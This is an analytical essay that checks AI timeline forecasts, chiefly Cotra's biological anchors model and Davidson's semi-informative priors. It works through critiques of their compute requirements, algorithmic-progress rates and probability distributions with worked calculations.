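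In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI through one huge run of trial and error. He also agrees that a shortage of suitable training data could delay it well beyond the date the model implies, and that a breakthrough could bring it much sooner. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, but Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. Karnofsky uses her model to set limits on what someone could reasonably believe. On her figures, by 2060 a developer could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take vast amounts of computation to attempt even once. By 2100 it could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. With that much computation, and decades to solve the other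 problems, he would be surprised if nobody had built transformative AI.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The argument about limits supports the later rows better than the first. If a certain amount of computation is enough, AI should arrive by the time developers can afford it, which justifies a high probability by 2100. But the argument gives no reason to think AI won't arrive much sooner through a method that needs less computation. To keep the probability for 2036 below 50%, Karnofsky has to add that he sees no particular reason to expect a completely different approach within 15 years. Yudkowsky attacked that assumption, and Karnofsky replied that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade,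 so it would be rash to count on something else replacing it by 2040.

Cotra expected errors in both directions and settled on treating her result as a rough central estimate, not purely as a limit. Readers who took 2050 as her best guess understood her correctly.

Yudkowsky had already considered the idea of an upper limit in his essay. The idea assumes that the design in question would work at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to existing designs would probably work, given decades of further innovation. Neither had much evidence about whether such designs would work, though the whole argument about limits depends on it.

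Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about what earlier forecasts show. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, which matches Cotra's median exactly. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years away and that some people who had used the same report expected transformative AI within 15, so people could use the method without arriving at 30 years. He also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive compared with the usual assumption that AI was too far off to think about. This defence of Moravec only works if AI arrives within a few decades, although Yudkowsky expected it even sooner than Karnofsky did.

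### Lin's doubts about current designs

Yudkowsky thought a method needing less compute would make Cotra's requirements too high, but Jennifer Lin worried that they might be too low. Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) questions whether the neural network designs of the time would ever reach AGI, however large developers made them. One argument that they would relies on a theorem showing that a large enough network can represent almost any function. Lin replied that training may not find a solution even if the network can represent it. She gave the example of a feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output. Such a network could in principle carry out the steps of addition, but training it on small numbers won't teach it to add larger ones. Cotra had used arithmetic to make the opposite point, that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing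 size would probably learn the general rules eventually.

One reader objected that feedforward networks are far more limited than other designs already in use. Lin agreed, and said she hadn't claimed to show that other designs couldn't scale. She had wanted to discourage people from relying on the theorem and to illustrate how someone might prove limits for other designs. Cotra had in mind more capable designs, such as the one behind GPT-3, so Lin's example is only weak evidence that Cotra's models would fail.

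The remaining disagreement was over a single probability. In the discussion of Lin's review, a commenter described her worry as a "special sauce" in the brain, some feature of its design that lies outside current methods and would probably be missed by an attempt to imitate evolution. The commenter thought Lin gave this about a 50% chance, compared with Cotra's 10%, and considered even 5% generous. Lin accepted the description. Cotra's 10% is the weight her table gives to the case where none of the anchors is high enough. She had written that 25% might be defensible but that she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

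The forecast depends heavily on the 90% probability that one of the anchors is high enough. By Epoch AI's reading, Cotra's model gives a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 78% by 2100. All of that probability comes from cases in which an anchor is high enough. If the 90% were 50% and everything else stayed the same, the chances would drop to about 26% by 2050 and 43% by 2100, and the median would move past 2100. Lin made the same point without numbers. She wrote that someone who thinks the missing ingredient is large may be "basically unmoved" by Cotra's calculation. She wanted more work on estimating its size, and the commenter agreed that uncertainty about it might dominate the debate, but neither could offer much more than intuition.

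### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

The evolution anchor matters to Karnofsky's argument because it is meant to be so high that almost nobody could call it too low. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a search using as much computation should produce it again. Cotra thought engineers would probably need far less. Training AlphaStar took less computation than evolution performed in one second, yet AlphaStar can play StarCraft, while the earliest animals with neurons were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

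Lin doubts that the limit holds, because researchers don't know how to define a set of designs that contains a general intelligence and that they could search efficiently. A simplified digital version of evolution might leave out whatever made intelligence possible, and a nearly complete one might be too large to search even with 10^44 FLOP, a thousand times Cotra's estimate.

One reader replied that nobody would simulate evolution literally. Researchers would skip most of the biology and set challenges that reward intelligence, which natural environments rarely do, so the search would run far faster. This deals with the amount of computation needed, but it makes the other problem worse because every shortcut is another guess about what intelligence can evolve without.

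In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines*, forecaster Nuño Sempere questions the compute estimate itself. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP cover only nervous systems, but simulating animals would also require simulating an environment for them. When discussing horizon lengths, she had expected that running an environment would take much less computation than running the model that acts in it. That is reasonable for a model the size of a human brain, but much less so for a nematode performing 10,000 FLOP per second, because even a crude simulation of the soil around it could easily take more than that.

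A commenter on Sempere's post thought a shortcut might cut the required computation by six orders of magnitude. There was also an objection that the evolution anchor hardly matters, since nobody will use close to that much computation unless AI takes a very long time to arrive, and that Cotra's spreadsheet already lets each anchor fall at its own rate. In that spreadsheet, better methods reduce the evolution requirement from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^36 by 2100. Better ways of training networks don't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate worlds, though, so a reader who accepts Sempere's point might expect a slower fall.

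A further problem comes from anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence as observers. *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022), a collection of the main contributions to the debate, lists a post in which the forecaster Ege Erdil asks whether this reasoning undercuts the evolution anchor. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to do so on almost every other. Suppose it succeeds on one planet in a million. Anyone who repeated the process with 10^41 FLOP should then expect to fail, and would need about 10^47 FLOP on average for each success. One success on Earth therefore doesn't guarantee that 10^41 FLOP would be enough a second time, though the argument doesn't supply a better figure, because nobody knows the true success rate.

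Ahuja and Schmidt gathered criticisms of this kind in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) and summarised how much each would change the estimate. They worked on the paper part-time for two months and released it as an unpolished draft.

Even if all these criticisms are right, they barely affect Cotra's median, because the evolution anchor has a weight of only 10% and the dates it implies are already mostly beyond 2100. The criticisms matter more for Karnofsky's confidence about 2100, which rests partly on the idea that developers will by then be able to afford as much computation as evolution performed.

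### The lifetime anchor and twelve more orders of magnitude

Other critics thought Cotra had given too little weight to the low end. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, has defended the lifetime anchor for AI inspired by the brain. If researchers worked out how the brain learns and wrote a program that learned the same way, their work would take the place of evolution, and training the program would correspond to a childhood. The training might need little more computation than a brain performs while growing up.

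Cotra had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, because she knew of no plausible way to cut networks' data requirements so sharply within a few years. Her argument from the market is less convincing here. She reasoned that companies could easily have found the $30 million to $1 billion that such a training run might cost, and would have done it if it worked. But if the obstacle is a discovery that nobody has made, companies would have had nothing to spend the money on. This also makes the lifetime anchor hard to use in a forecast, because a model that projects the supply of computation can't predict when such a discovery will come.

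In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, set biology aside and asked what people could build if they suddenly had a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more computation. In a comment on Aldred's collection, he called this the closest thing to a public rebuttal of Cotra's report that he had written. GPT-3 took somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so the thought experiment allows for training runs of at least 10^35 FLOP. That is above the medians of four of Cotra's anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, and far below the medians of the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Someone who can think of several projects that would almost certainly succeed with 10^35 FLOP ought to give those last two anchors less weight, which makes the forecast date earlier.

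Karnofsky used the same intuition when he wrote that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute". Kokotajlo's question lets a reviewer judge particular projects without first deciding whether worms or genomes are relevant. But nobody has tried the projects, and a reader who shares Lin's doubts could expect all of them to fail.

### How much the choice of anchor mattered

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested how changing the anchors affects the date. In his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, he dropped the genome anchor and gave the other five 20% each. He also cut the ceiling on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, reduced economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up the improvement in methods. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This doesn't show how much the anchors mattered, because some of the changes moved the date later and others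 moved it earlier.

Alexander's later result is easier to interpret. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he reports that the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Cotra gives the three anchors below this medium-horizon one 5%, 20% and 10% of the weight, or 35% in total. She gives the two above it 15% and 10%, and the case where no anchor is high enough another 10%, which also makes 35%. The middle of the combined distribution therefore falls close to the middle of the medium-horizon anchor's distribution.

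The anchors cancel out because of the weights Cotra chose, and they might not if someone gave the long horizon more weight than the short one. The result also concerns only the median. The chance of transformative AI by 2036, which Open Philanthropy cared about most, could be more sensitive to the low anchors, because they contribute a disproportionate share of the probability in the early years. Alexander couldn't tell whether the method had worked as intended or Cotra had been lucky.

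Choosing a single anchor from either end of the range would still shift the forecast date by many years. The medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take about twenty years to grow that much at the rates Cotra assumed, but about seven at the rate Alexander cites for recent years, a little over tenfold a year. A mistake about the compute requirement therefore shifts the date by fewer years when effective compute grows faster. Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress.

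The anchors matter more if computation gets cheaper more slowly. The forecaster Matthew Barnett, whose comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* appeared in February 2022, has argued that the price of computation was lately halving about every 3.5 years, not every 2.5 as Cotra assumed. Her report includes a conservative version with the slower rate and a lower ceiling on hardware improvements, and that version's median is 2100. Karnofsky took some comfort from this, since even pessimistic inputs pointed to transformative AI within the century. Barnett replied that they barely did so. Karnofsky also expected developers to put more effort into software if hardware improved slowly. Barnett doubted that this would compensate, because developers need hardware to test new methods.

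Alexander's 2026 discussion also conflates Cotra's horizon length, which describes how a model learns, with METR's time horizon, which describes what a model can do once trained. Alexander concludes that the anchor with a horizon of seconds is ruled out because METR has found that AI systems can complete many tasks that take people hours. He also cites the AI Futures Project's guess that AI will need a time horizon of weeks to months before it can seriously improve itself, and says that if this is right, Cotra's horizons of seconds, hours and years were all wrong by at least a factor of ten.

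A model could learn mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, and then complete a task that takes a person all day. Cotra gave this kind of transfer as one reason the short-horizon anchor might be right. METR's results therefore don't rule out that anchor. They could even support it, depending on how much of the models' ability comes from short-horizon training rather than practice on long tasks.

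## Checking the growth rates, above all algorithmic progress

Once a modeller has chosen a compute requirement, the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows towards it. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and hardware prices fairly well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which Cotra had said she had studied less than any other input.

### The study behind Cotra's rate

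Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown. They compared newer image-recognition networks with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. They trained publicly available versions of the newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and noted when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the computation used by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through the collection. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. This means that the computation needed halved about every 16 months, or that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

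Some of the researchers' choices affected the measured gain. Adjusting how quickly the networks learned early in training often made it two to four times larger, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. AlexNet had reached almost its full accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44, which is still about 1.6 times a year over seven years.

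The choice of task made a much bigger difference. The computation needed to reach a higher accuracy target on the same pictures halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as before. But in machine translation, the computation needed for a given quality fell 61-fold in three years, or about fourfold a year. Gains in the games Go and Dota were faster still, although each came from a single research group over a year or less, and Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing them with the others. Cotra's main source already contained evidence of far faster progress in language than in images.

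Hernandez and Brown also thought that the 44-fold figure might greatly underestimate progress, even for images. Their method can only measure savings on something a network has already achieved. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and scaling up an earlier system to match it might have taken an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, they suggested that an early DeepMind game-playing network might have needed at least 1,000 times more computation to play Go as well as AlphaGo. Nobody runs such experiments, so these savings aren't counted. This matters for timeline reports because nobody has yet trained a transformative model.

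### Cotra's adjustment

Cotra's halving time of 2 to 3.5 years means that methods become only 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient each year. In an explanation that Alexander reprinted in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, she wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other three main components.

She started from the 16-month halving time and lengthened it by judgment. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. They can't do this for the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody has built one. Any reduction would have to come from improvements to other models that happened to carry over. She also thought that halving the compute might require separate advances in several areas, such as vision,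 language and motor control.

The argument about uncounted savings supports an adjustment in the opposite direction, and neither argument shows how large the adjustment should be. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate than the paper's.

The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's from 2013, which covered six areas of computing and mostly predated deep learning. Cotra didn't examine it in detail. She relied on someone familiar with it, who thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Hernandez and Brown had also cited commercial software for a type of optimisation problem, which had doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. But the chief executive of a company that sells such software had designed the benchmark behind that figure, and he had an incentive to show rapid progress.

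### Early criticism of the growth assumptions

In 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's elaborate model rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and forecasters often use it as shorthand for the falling price of computation. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford almost any training run, including one as large as the evolution anchor. The essay appears in Aldred's collection as *On bio anchors*.

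Alexander never fully understood the objection. He replied that any forecast assumes some background conditions, and that the model is still useful for calculating when developers will have enough computation.

Judging by Cotra's own growth rates, nostalgebraist seems to have overstated how much the forecast depends on hardware prices over the next few decades. From 2025, Cotra assumes that spending and computation per dollar each grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year and that methods improve at a similar rate, so each contributes roughly a third of the growth in effective compute. But once spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP, nearly all the growth has to come from cheaper hardware and better methods, so the later dates depend heavily on hardware prices.

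Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that readers should be wary of the algorithmic progress forecast, because Cotra had spent little time on it and based it on one paper about image recognition. Alexander considers this the more important criticism in hindsight. The model did depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, but the one that went wrong was the rate of algorithmic progress, not the price of hardware.

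In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn replaced several of Cotra's inputs and ran her model again.

| Input or result | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithmic efficiency to double | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Time for computation per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
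| Running computation compared with the brain | 10 times as much | About a third | A tenth |
| Weight on evolution and genome anchors together | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median date | About 2052 | About 2036 | About 2032 |

He argued that language models were improving faster than the image networks in Cotra's source. He also thought she had missed the gains from better software for AI chips, such as compilers and programming libraries. AI was starting to contribute as well, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

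Algorithmic progress explains only part of the 16-year difference between the medians. Lowering the running computation from ten times the brain's to a third of the brain's removes one and a half orders of magnitude, or about four years at Cotra's growth rates. Changing the weights also had an effect.

Alexander credits Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, with correctly guessing that methods would improve faster than Cotra expected. But Hobbhahn's best guess is only 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, roughly the rate for images before Cotra lowered it. Even his aggressive estimate is only twofold a year, well below the threefold that Epoch AI later measured. He was also wrong to expect slower hardware improvement than Cotra did, the one change he made that pushed the date later. He said in December 2023 that he had been looking at a high-precision kind of arithmetic that AI developers no longer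 relied on. By then he expected AGI by 2030.

Hobbhahn wrote that he had collected his disagreements with Cotra's report first and that the earlier dates followed from them. He said he hadn't picked only the disagreements that led to earlier dates. Like Barnett in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, he objected to her use of single values for uncertain inputs.

### Crox's comparison with measured growth

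In 2025 John Crox checked the growth rates in Davidson's compute-centric model against Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander used the comparison in his Astral Codex Ten essay to grade Cotra's report as well. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

The measured growth came from physical computation increasing 3.6 times a year and the efficiency of its use tripling each year. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.) Cotra and Davidson had expected efficiency to improve by about 1.3 times a year, which implies that they expected physical computation to grow about 2.8 times a year. They were close on spending and hardware prices, but neither allowed for developers running each training job for longer.

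A simple calculation shows how much each error mattered. Alexander describes AI as having to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take it from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to about 10^35. At a constant growth rate, the time required is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Rates used | Physical computation, per year | Algorithmic progress, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years needed |
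|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes more than eight of the ten years' difference. Correcting physical computation alone removes fewer than four.

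Alexander's starting figure of 3.6 may overstate the growth that the earlier models assumed. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times a year, compared with a measured rate of about 12. Cotra's rates for 2025 onwards multiply to between 2.1 and 2.5. The 3.6 may describe the years before 2025, when she expected spending to rise faster.

At her later rates, twelve orders of magnitude would take 31 to 37 years, or longer once spending reached its ceiling. They would take about 26 years using the 16-month halving time without slowing it, and about 17 if methods improved threefold a year and her other rates stayed the same. Her slowdown therefore added 5 to 11 years and starting from image recognition added about nine more, so a reviewer who objected only to the slowdown would have found roughly half of the problem.

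Crox also recalculated the date in Davidson's model, and Alexander reports that the model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. The faster growth rates account for only part of that change. On their own, they moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest came from a lower compute requirement. In Davidson's model, AI needs about a million times more effective compute to automate all tasks than to automate 1% of them, so an estimate of how much AI can already automate implies an estimate of the compute needed for full automation. Crox guessed that late-2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. His overall figure of 2030 is an average across faster and slower scenarios.

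The 2.5% figure is much less certain than the growth rates. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted that the figure was hard to base on data. The model gives 2034 if you accept Epoch AI's measurements but reject his guess about automation.

Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort, so Crox couldn't enter a threefold annual rate directly. Each doubling of effort, measured in researchers and computation for experiments, produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To get a threefold gain, Crox had to make research effort grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Companies can't sustain that growth for long unless AI does much of the work. In his central scenario, Crox let algorithmic progress slow to a factor of about 2.25 a year by the early 2030s.

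Crox also expected growth in physical computation to slow, from about 4 times a year to 2.5, as the cost of the data centres approached $1 trillion. The supply of chips was still growing very fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from that November that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, had doubled in one quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and a shift to more powerful ones accounted for the rest. Shipments of one type of chip over three months are a poor guide to the size of training runs, but they show no sign of the slowdown Crox expected.

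### Why a single rate is hard to measure

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress by comparing two curves. In Epoch AI's description, each curve plots an AI model's capability against the computation used to train it. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because the model reaches the same capability with less computation. The size of the shift is the gain in efficiency.

This works well if the curve shifts by the same factor everywhere. But suppose a new method cuts the computation for a simple task from 100 units to 50, and for a hard one from 10,000 to 1,000. The gain is twofold on the first task and tenfold on the second, so no single figure describes both. Alexander explains Cotra's error in a similar way. He says researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while those working on the most advanced AI still had plenty left to find.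 He adds that later research found the apparent speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

The choice of task doesn't fully explain the gap between Cotra's rate and later ones. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed for image recognition was halving about every nine months, which means efficiency was improving about 2.5 times a year. That is much faster than the figure Cotra used for the same kind of task, so some of the gap may come from how researchers measured progress.

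Some methods also help only when developers have a lot of computation. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, outperforms older designs at the size of today's models but does worse at small sizes, so an experiment on small models would have missed its main advantage. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran some small tests, as a researcher there describes in an article published by Epoch AI. The team found that researchers had needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the biggest advances, and couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions.

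If that is right, the usual formula for effective compute is misleading, because it multiplies physical computation by algorithmic progress as if each would continue without the other. If developers stopped building larger computers, they would lose the chance to find and use methods that work only at large scale, so algorithmic progress would slow too. The same dependence on computing power would limit the research speedup that AI 2027 assumes will come from AI writing code faster. But the XLab team's evidence comes from past advances and small tests, so it doesn't show how much progress would slow.

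Several recent estimates for language models agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes three of them:

- Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about four times a year.
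- Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three times a year, also in 2025.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates don't all measure the same thing. Amodei offered his figure as an informed guess. Gundlach and colleagues started from the fall in AI model prices and subtracted the part due to cheaper hardware. They used only open models, whose prices depend less on how much competition a company faces. But a fall in price can reflect cheaper ways of running a finished model, which don't necessarily make the next one cheaper to train. Only Epoch AI's estimate directly measures the quantity in Cotra's formula.

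In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of capability, it identifies the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least computation, and measures how quickly the record fell. A weighted average across levels gives a 60-fold improvement per year, which means the computation needed halves every two months.

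This average depends on weights the author chose by judgment. Some individual levels gave rates of about 17 to 26 times a year, still far above three. The analysis also leaves out many companies' private models, because outsiders don't know how much computation they took to train.

Even if the 60-fold figure is correct, a forecaster shouldn't put it into Cotra's model, because it measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Those developers know the level can be reached, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The first company to reach a new level has none of these advantages. With Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, the 60-fold rate would make effective compute grow by twelve orders of magnitude in about six years. The work on AlexNet also measured catching up, but gave a rate of only 1.7 times a year,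 so knowing that a rate measures catching up isn't enough to judge whether it is too high or too low.

Forecasts that extend any of these rates for decades also assume that improvements accumulate. Some do, but careful tuning of one model may be useless for its successor. If researchers make one kind of model three times cheaper to train this year and a different kind three times cheaper next year, neither becomes nine times cheaper. Measurements over short periods can't easily distinguish gains limited to one model from lasting ones.

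Cotra's original reason for caution still applies to the new measurements. Language models are improving on benchmarks that researchers can work on directly, and a transformative model might benefit less. Her adjustment made the halving time about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as her source's. The same adjustment would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.5 to 2.1 times a year. With her other rates unchanged, twelve orders of magnitude would then take 21 to 28 years, still about ten years less than in her model.

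Crox allowed for similar doubts in his conservative scenario, where he cut algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year because critics thought Epoch AI's estimate was too high. He also assumed that growth in physical computation would slow sharply, but he set the requirement for full automation at 10^35 FLOP, a tenth of Davidson's. The scenario put full automation in about 2035, five years before Davidson's original date.

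## Checking the probability distributions

Growth rates and compute requirements largely determine the middle of a forecast. Open Philanthropy cared more about the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, which also depends on the shape of the probability distribution. Two models with the same median can give very different probabilities of transformative AI by 2036. Davidson's semi-informative priors report is a good place to start because a reader can recalculate its simplest result by hand.

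### Recalculating the 4% estimate

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, each year since 1956 is a trial, and the chance that the next one succeeds is:

1 / (N + n/s)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, n is the number of failures so far, and s is what Davidson calls the number of virtual successes. The forecaster starts as if they had already seen s successes in s × N trials before 1956. With s = 1 and N = 300, that is one success in 300 imaginary trials, which becomes one success in 364 after 64 real failures.

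The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%, as Davidson reports. The same shortcut reproduces his results for other first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | Year by which AGI had even odds, as judged in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
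|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2005 | 16/129 = 12% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 16/179 = 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 16/379 = 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 16/1,079 = 1.5% |

With N = 2, the shortcut also reproduces the 20% from Laplace's rule, as 16/81. (Davidson's printed multiplication has one factor too many, so it covers 17 years, but the answer rounds to the same figure.)

The middle column follows from the formula, which gives a 50% chance of AGI after N − 1 trials when there is one virtual success. Davidson's central choice of 1 in 300 therefore implies that a well-informed person in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2255, which is easier to judge than the 1 in 300 figure itself.

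Davidson had little evidence for choosing the first-trial probability. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and tried to allow for the failures the list left out. He also considered how rarely technology transforms work and society, how many transformative technologies researchers were pursuing in 2020, and how long mathematicians take to resolve notable conjectures. The data on conjectures were the best, and showed about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year, but he thought them the least relevant. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three. Changing them by a factor of three in either direction gives a probability between 1.6% and 8.9% by 2036.

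The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failure lowers the starting estimate. If the estimate starts at 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers it to 1 in 1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1 in 200 with one, and 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson thought the first drop was too large and the last too small, and preferred a value between 0.5 and 1. At his central first-trial probability, the choice within that range makes little difference, since 0.5 gives 3.6% and 1 gives 4.2%.

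The record of 64 failures doesn't change the estimate much either. Without them, the formula would give about 5% for the same 16 years. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance far below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

He acknowledged that the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because AI systems in 2020 were plainly not close to AGI. He suggested also assuming no AGI by 2025, which lowers his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version, each further year without AGI reduces the numerator by one and leaves the denominator at 379. By the end of 2026 the estimate is 10/379, or 2.6%. It has fallen during a period of very fast progress in AI because this version deliberately excludes all evidence about what AI systems can do.

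### What counts as a trial

Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He assumed the field was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. A year of growth at 11% contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year at 4.3%. The 64 past years therefore count as about 160 years at the 4.3% rate, and the 16 future years as about 40. The same formula then gives a probability of 40/499, or 8%. Estimates of the field's growth in Davidson's sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which would give probabilities between 3% and 11%.

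The third version counts 1% increases in the computation used for the largest training run. The results for all three versions appear below. Those further to the right use a higher first-trial probability and less cautious forecasts of research effort and spending.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
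| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column has the highest values because a late starting date removes most of the failures. Davidson considered starting in 2000 because by then developers could afford roughly as much computation as a brain performs. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this later start raises the calendar-year result from 16/179 to 16/135.

The central column is slightly misleading because changing the trial from researcher-years to computation accounts for only part of the rise from 8% to 15%. Davidson's first estimate for computation was about 10%, and he reached 15% mostly by giving half the weight to versions with a late starting date. A reviewer should therefore check whether neighbouring figures in a table differ in only one input.

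Changing two inputs together can also have surprising effects. When Davidson assumed a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible, raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. If AGI had a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the first year, 64 years without it would be unlikely, so those years raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 67%.

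Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's model with diagrams. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong objected that a "first trial" of AGI isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson had already dealt with part of this objection, the problem that results can depend on how long a trial lasts. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month. Davidson avoids this dependence by first choosing the chance of success over a long period, such as 10% in 20 years, and then calculating the first-trial probability for the trial length he is using.

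That makes the length of a trial harmless, but research still isn't a series of identical attempts. Davidson replied that readers can ignore the trials and treat the formula as a curve showing how likely AGI is to require each amount of effort. They can then judge whether the curve has a reasonable shape.

### Hanson's objection to the low percentiles

Davidson's probability curve falls from the first trial onward, so it makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year. In his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Robin Hanson began by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, but his main objection was to the curve. If the true distribution starts low and rises to a peak, a curve that only falls will be most wrong at the earliest dates. Hanson was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median, but Davidson's main results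 were low percentiles, such as the chance of AGI by 2036.

The early probabilities are also the ones people most want to act on. A commenter on *broad timelines*, an essay about planning when AI's arrival date is very uncertain, argues that most people should concentrate on early dates, partly because those scenarios are riskier and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. Someone who accepts this will care about the early probabilities even if the median is decades away.

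Davidson argued that a different curve would probably change his answer by less than a factor of two if his views on the difficulty of AGI, the effect of past failures and the growth of inputs stayed the same. He tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the early years much less likely, and adjusted it to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

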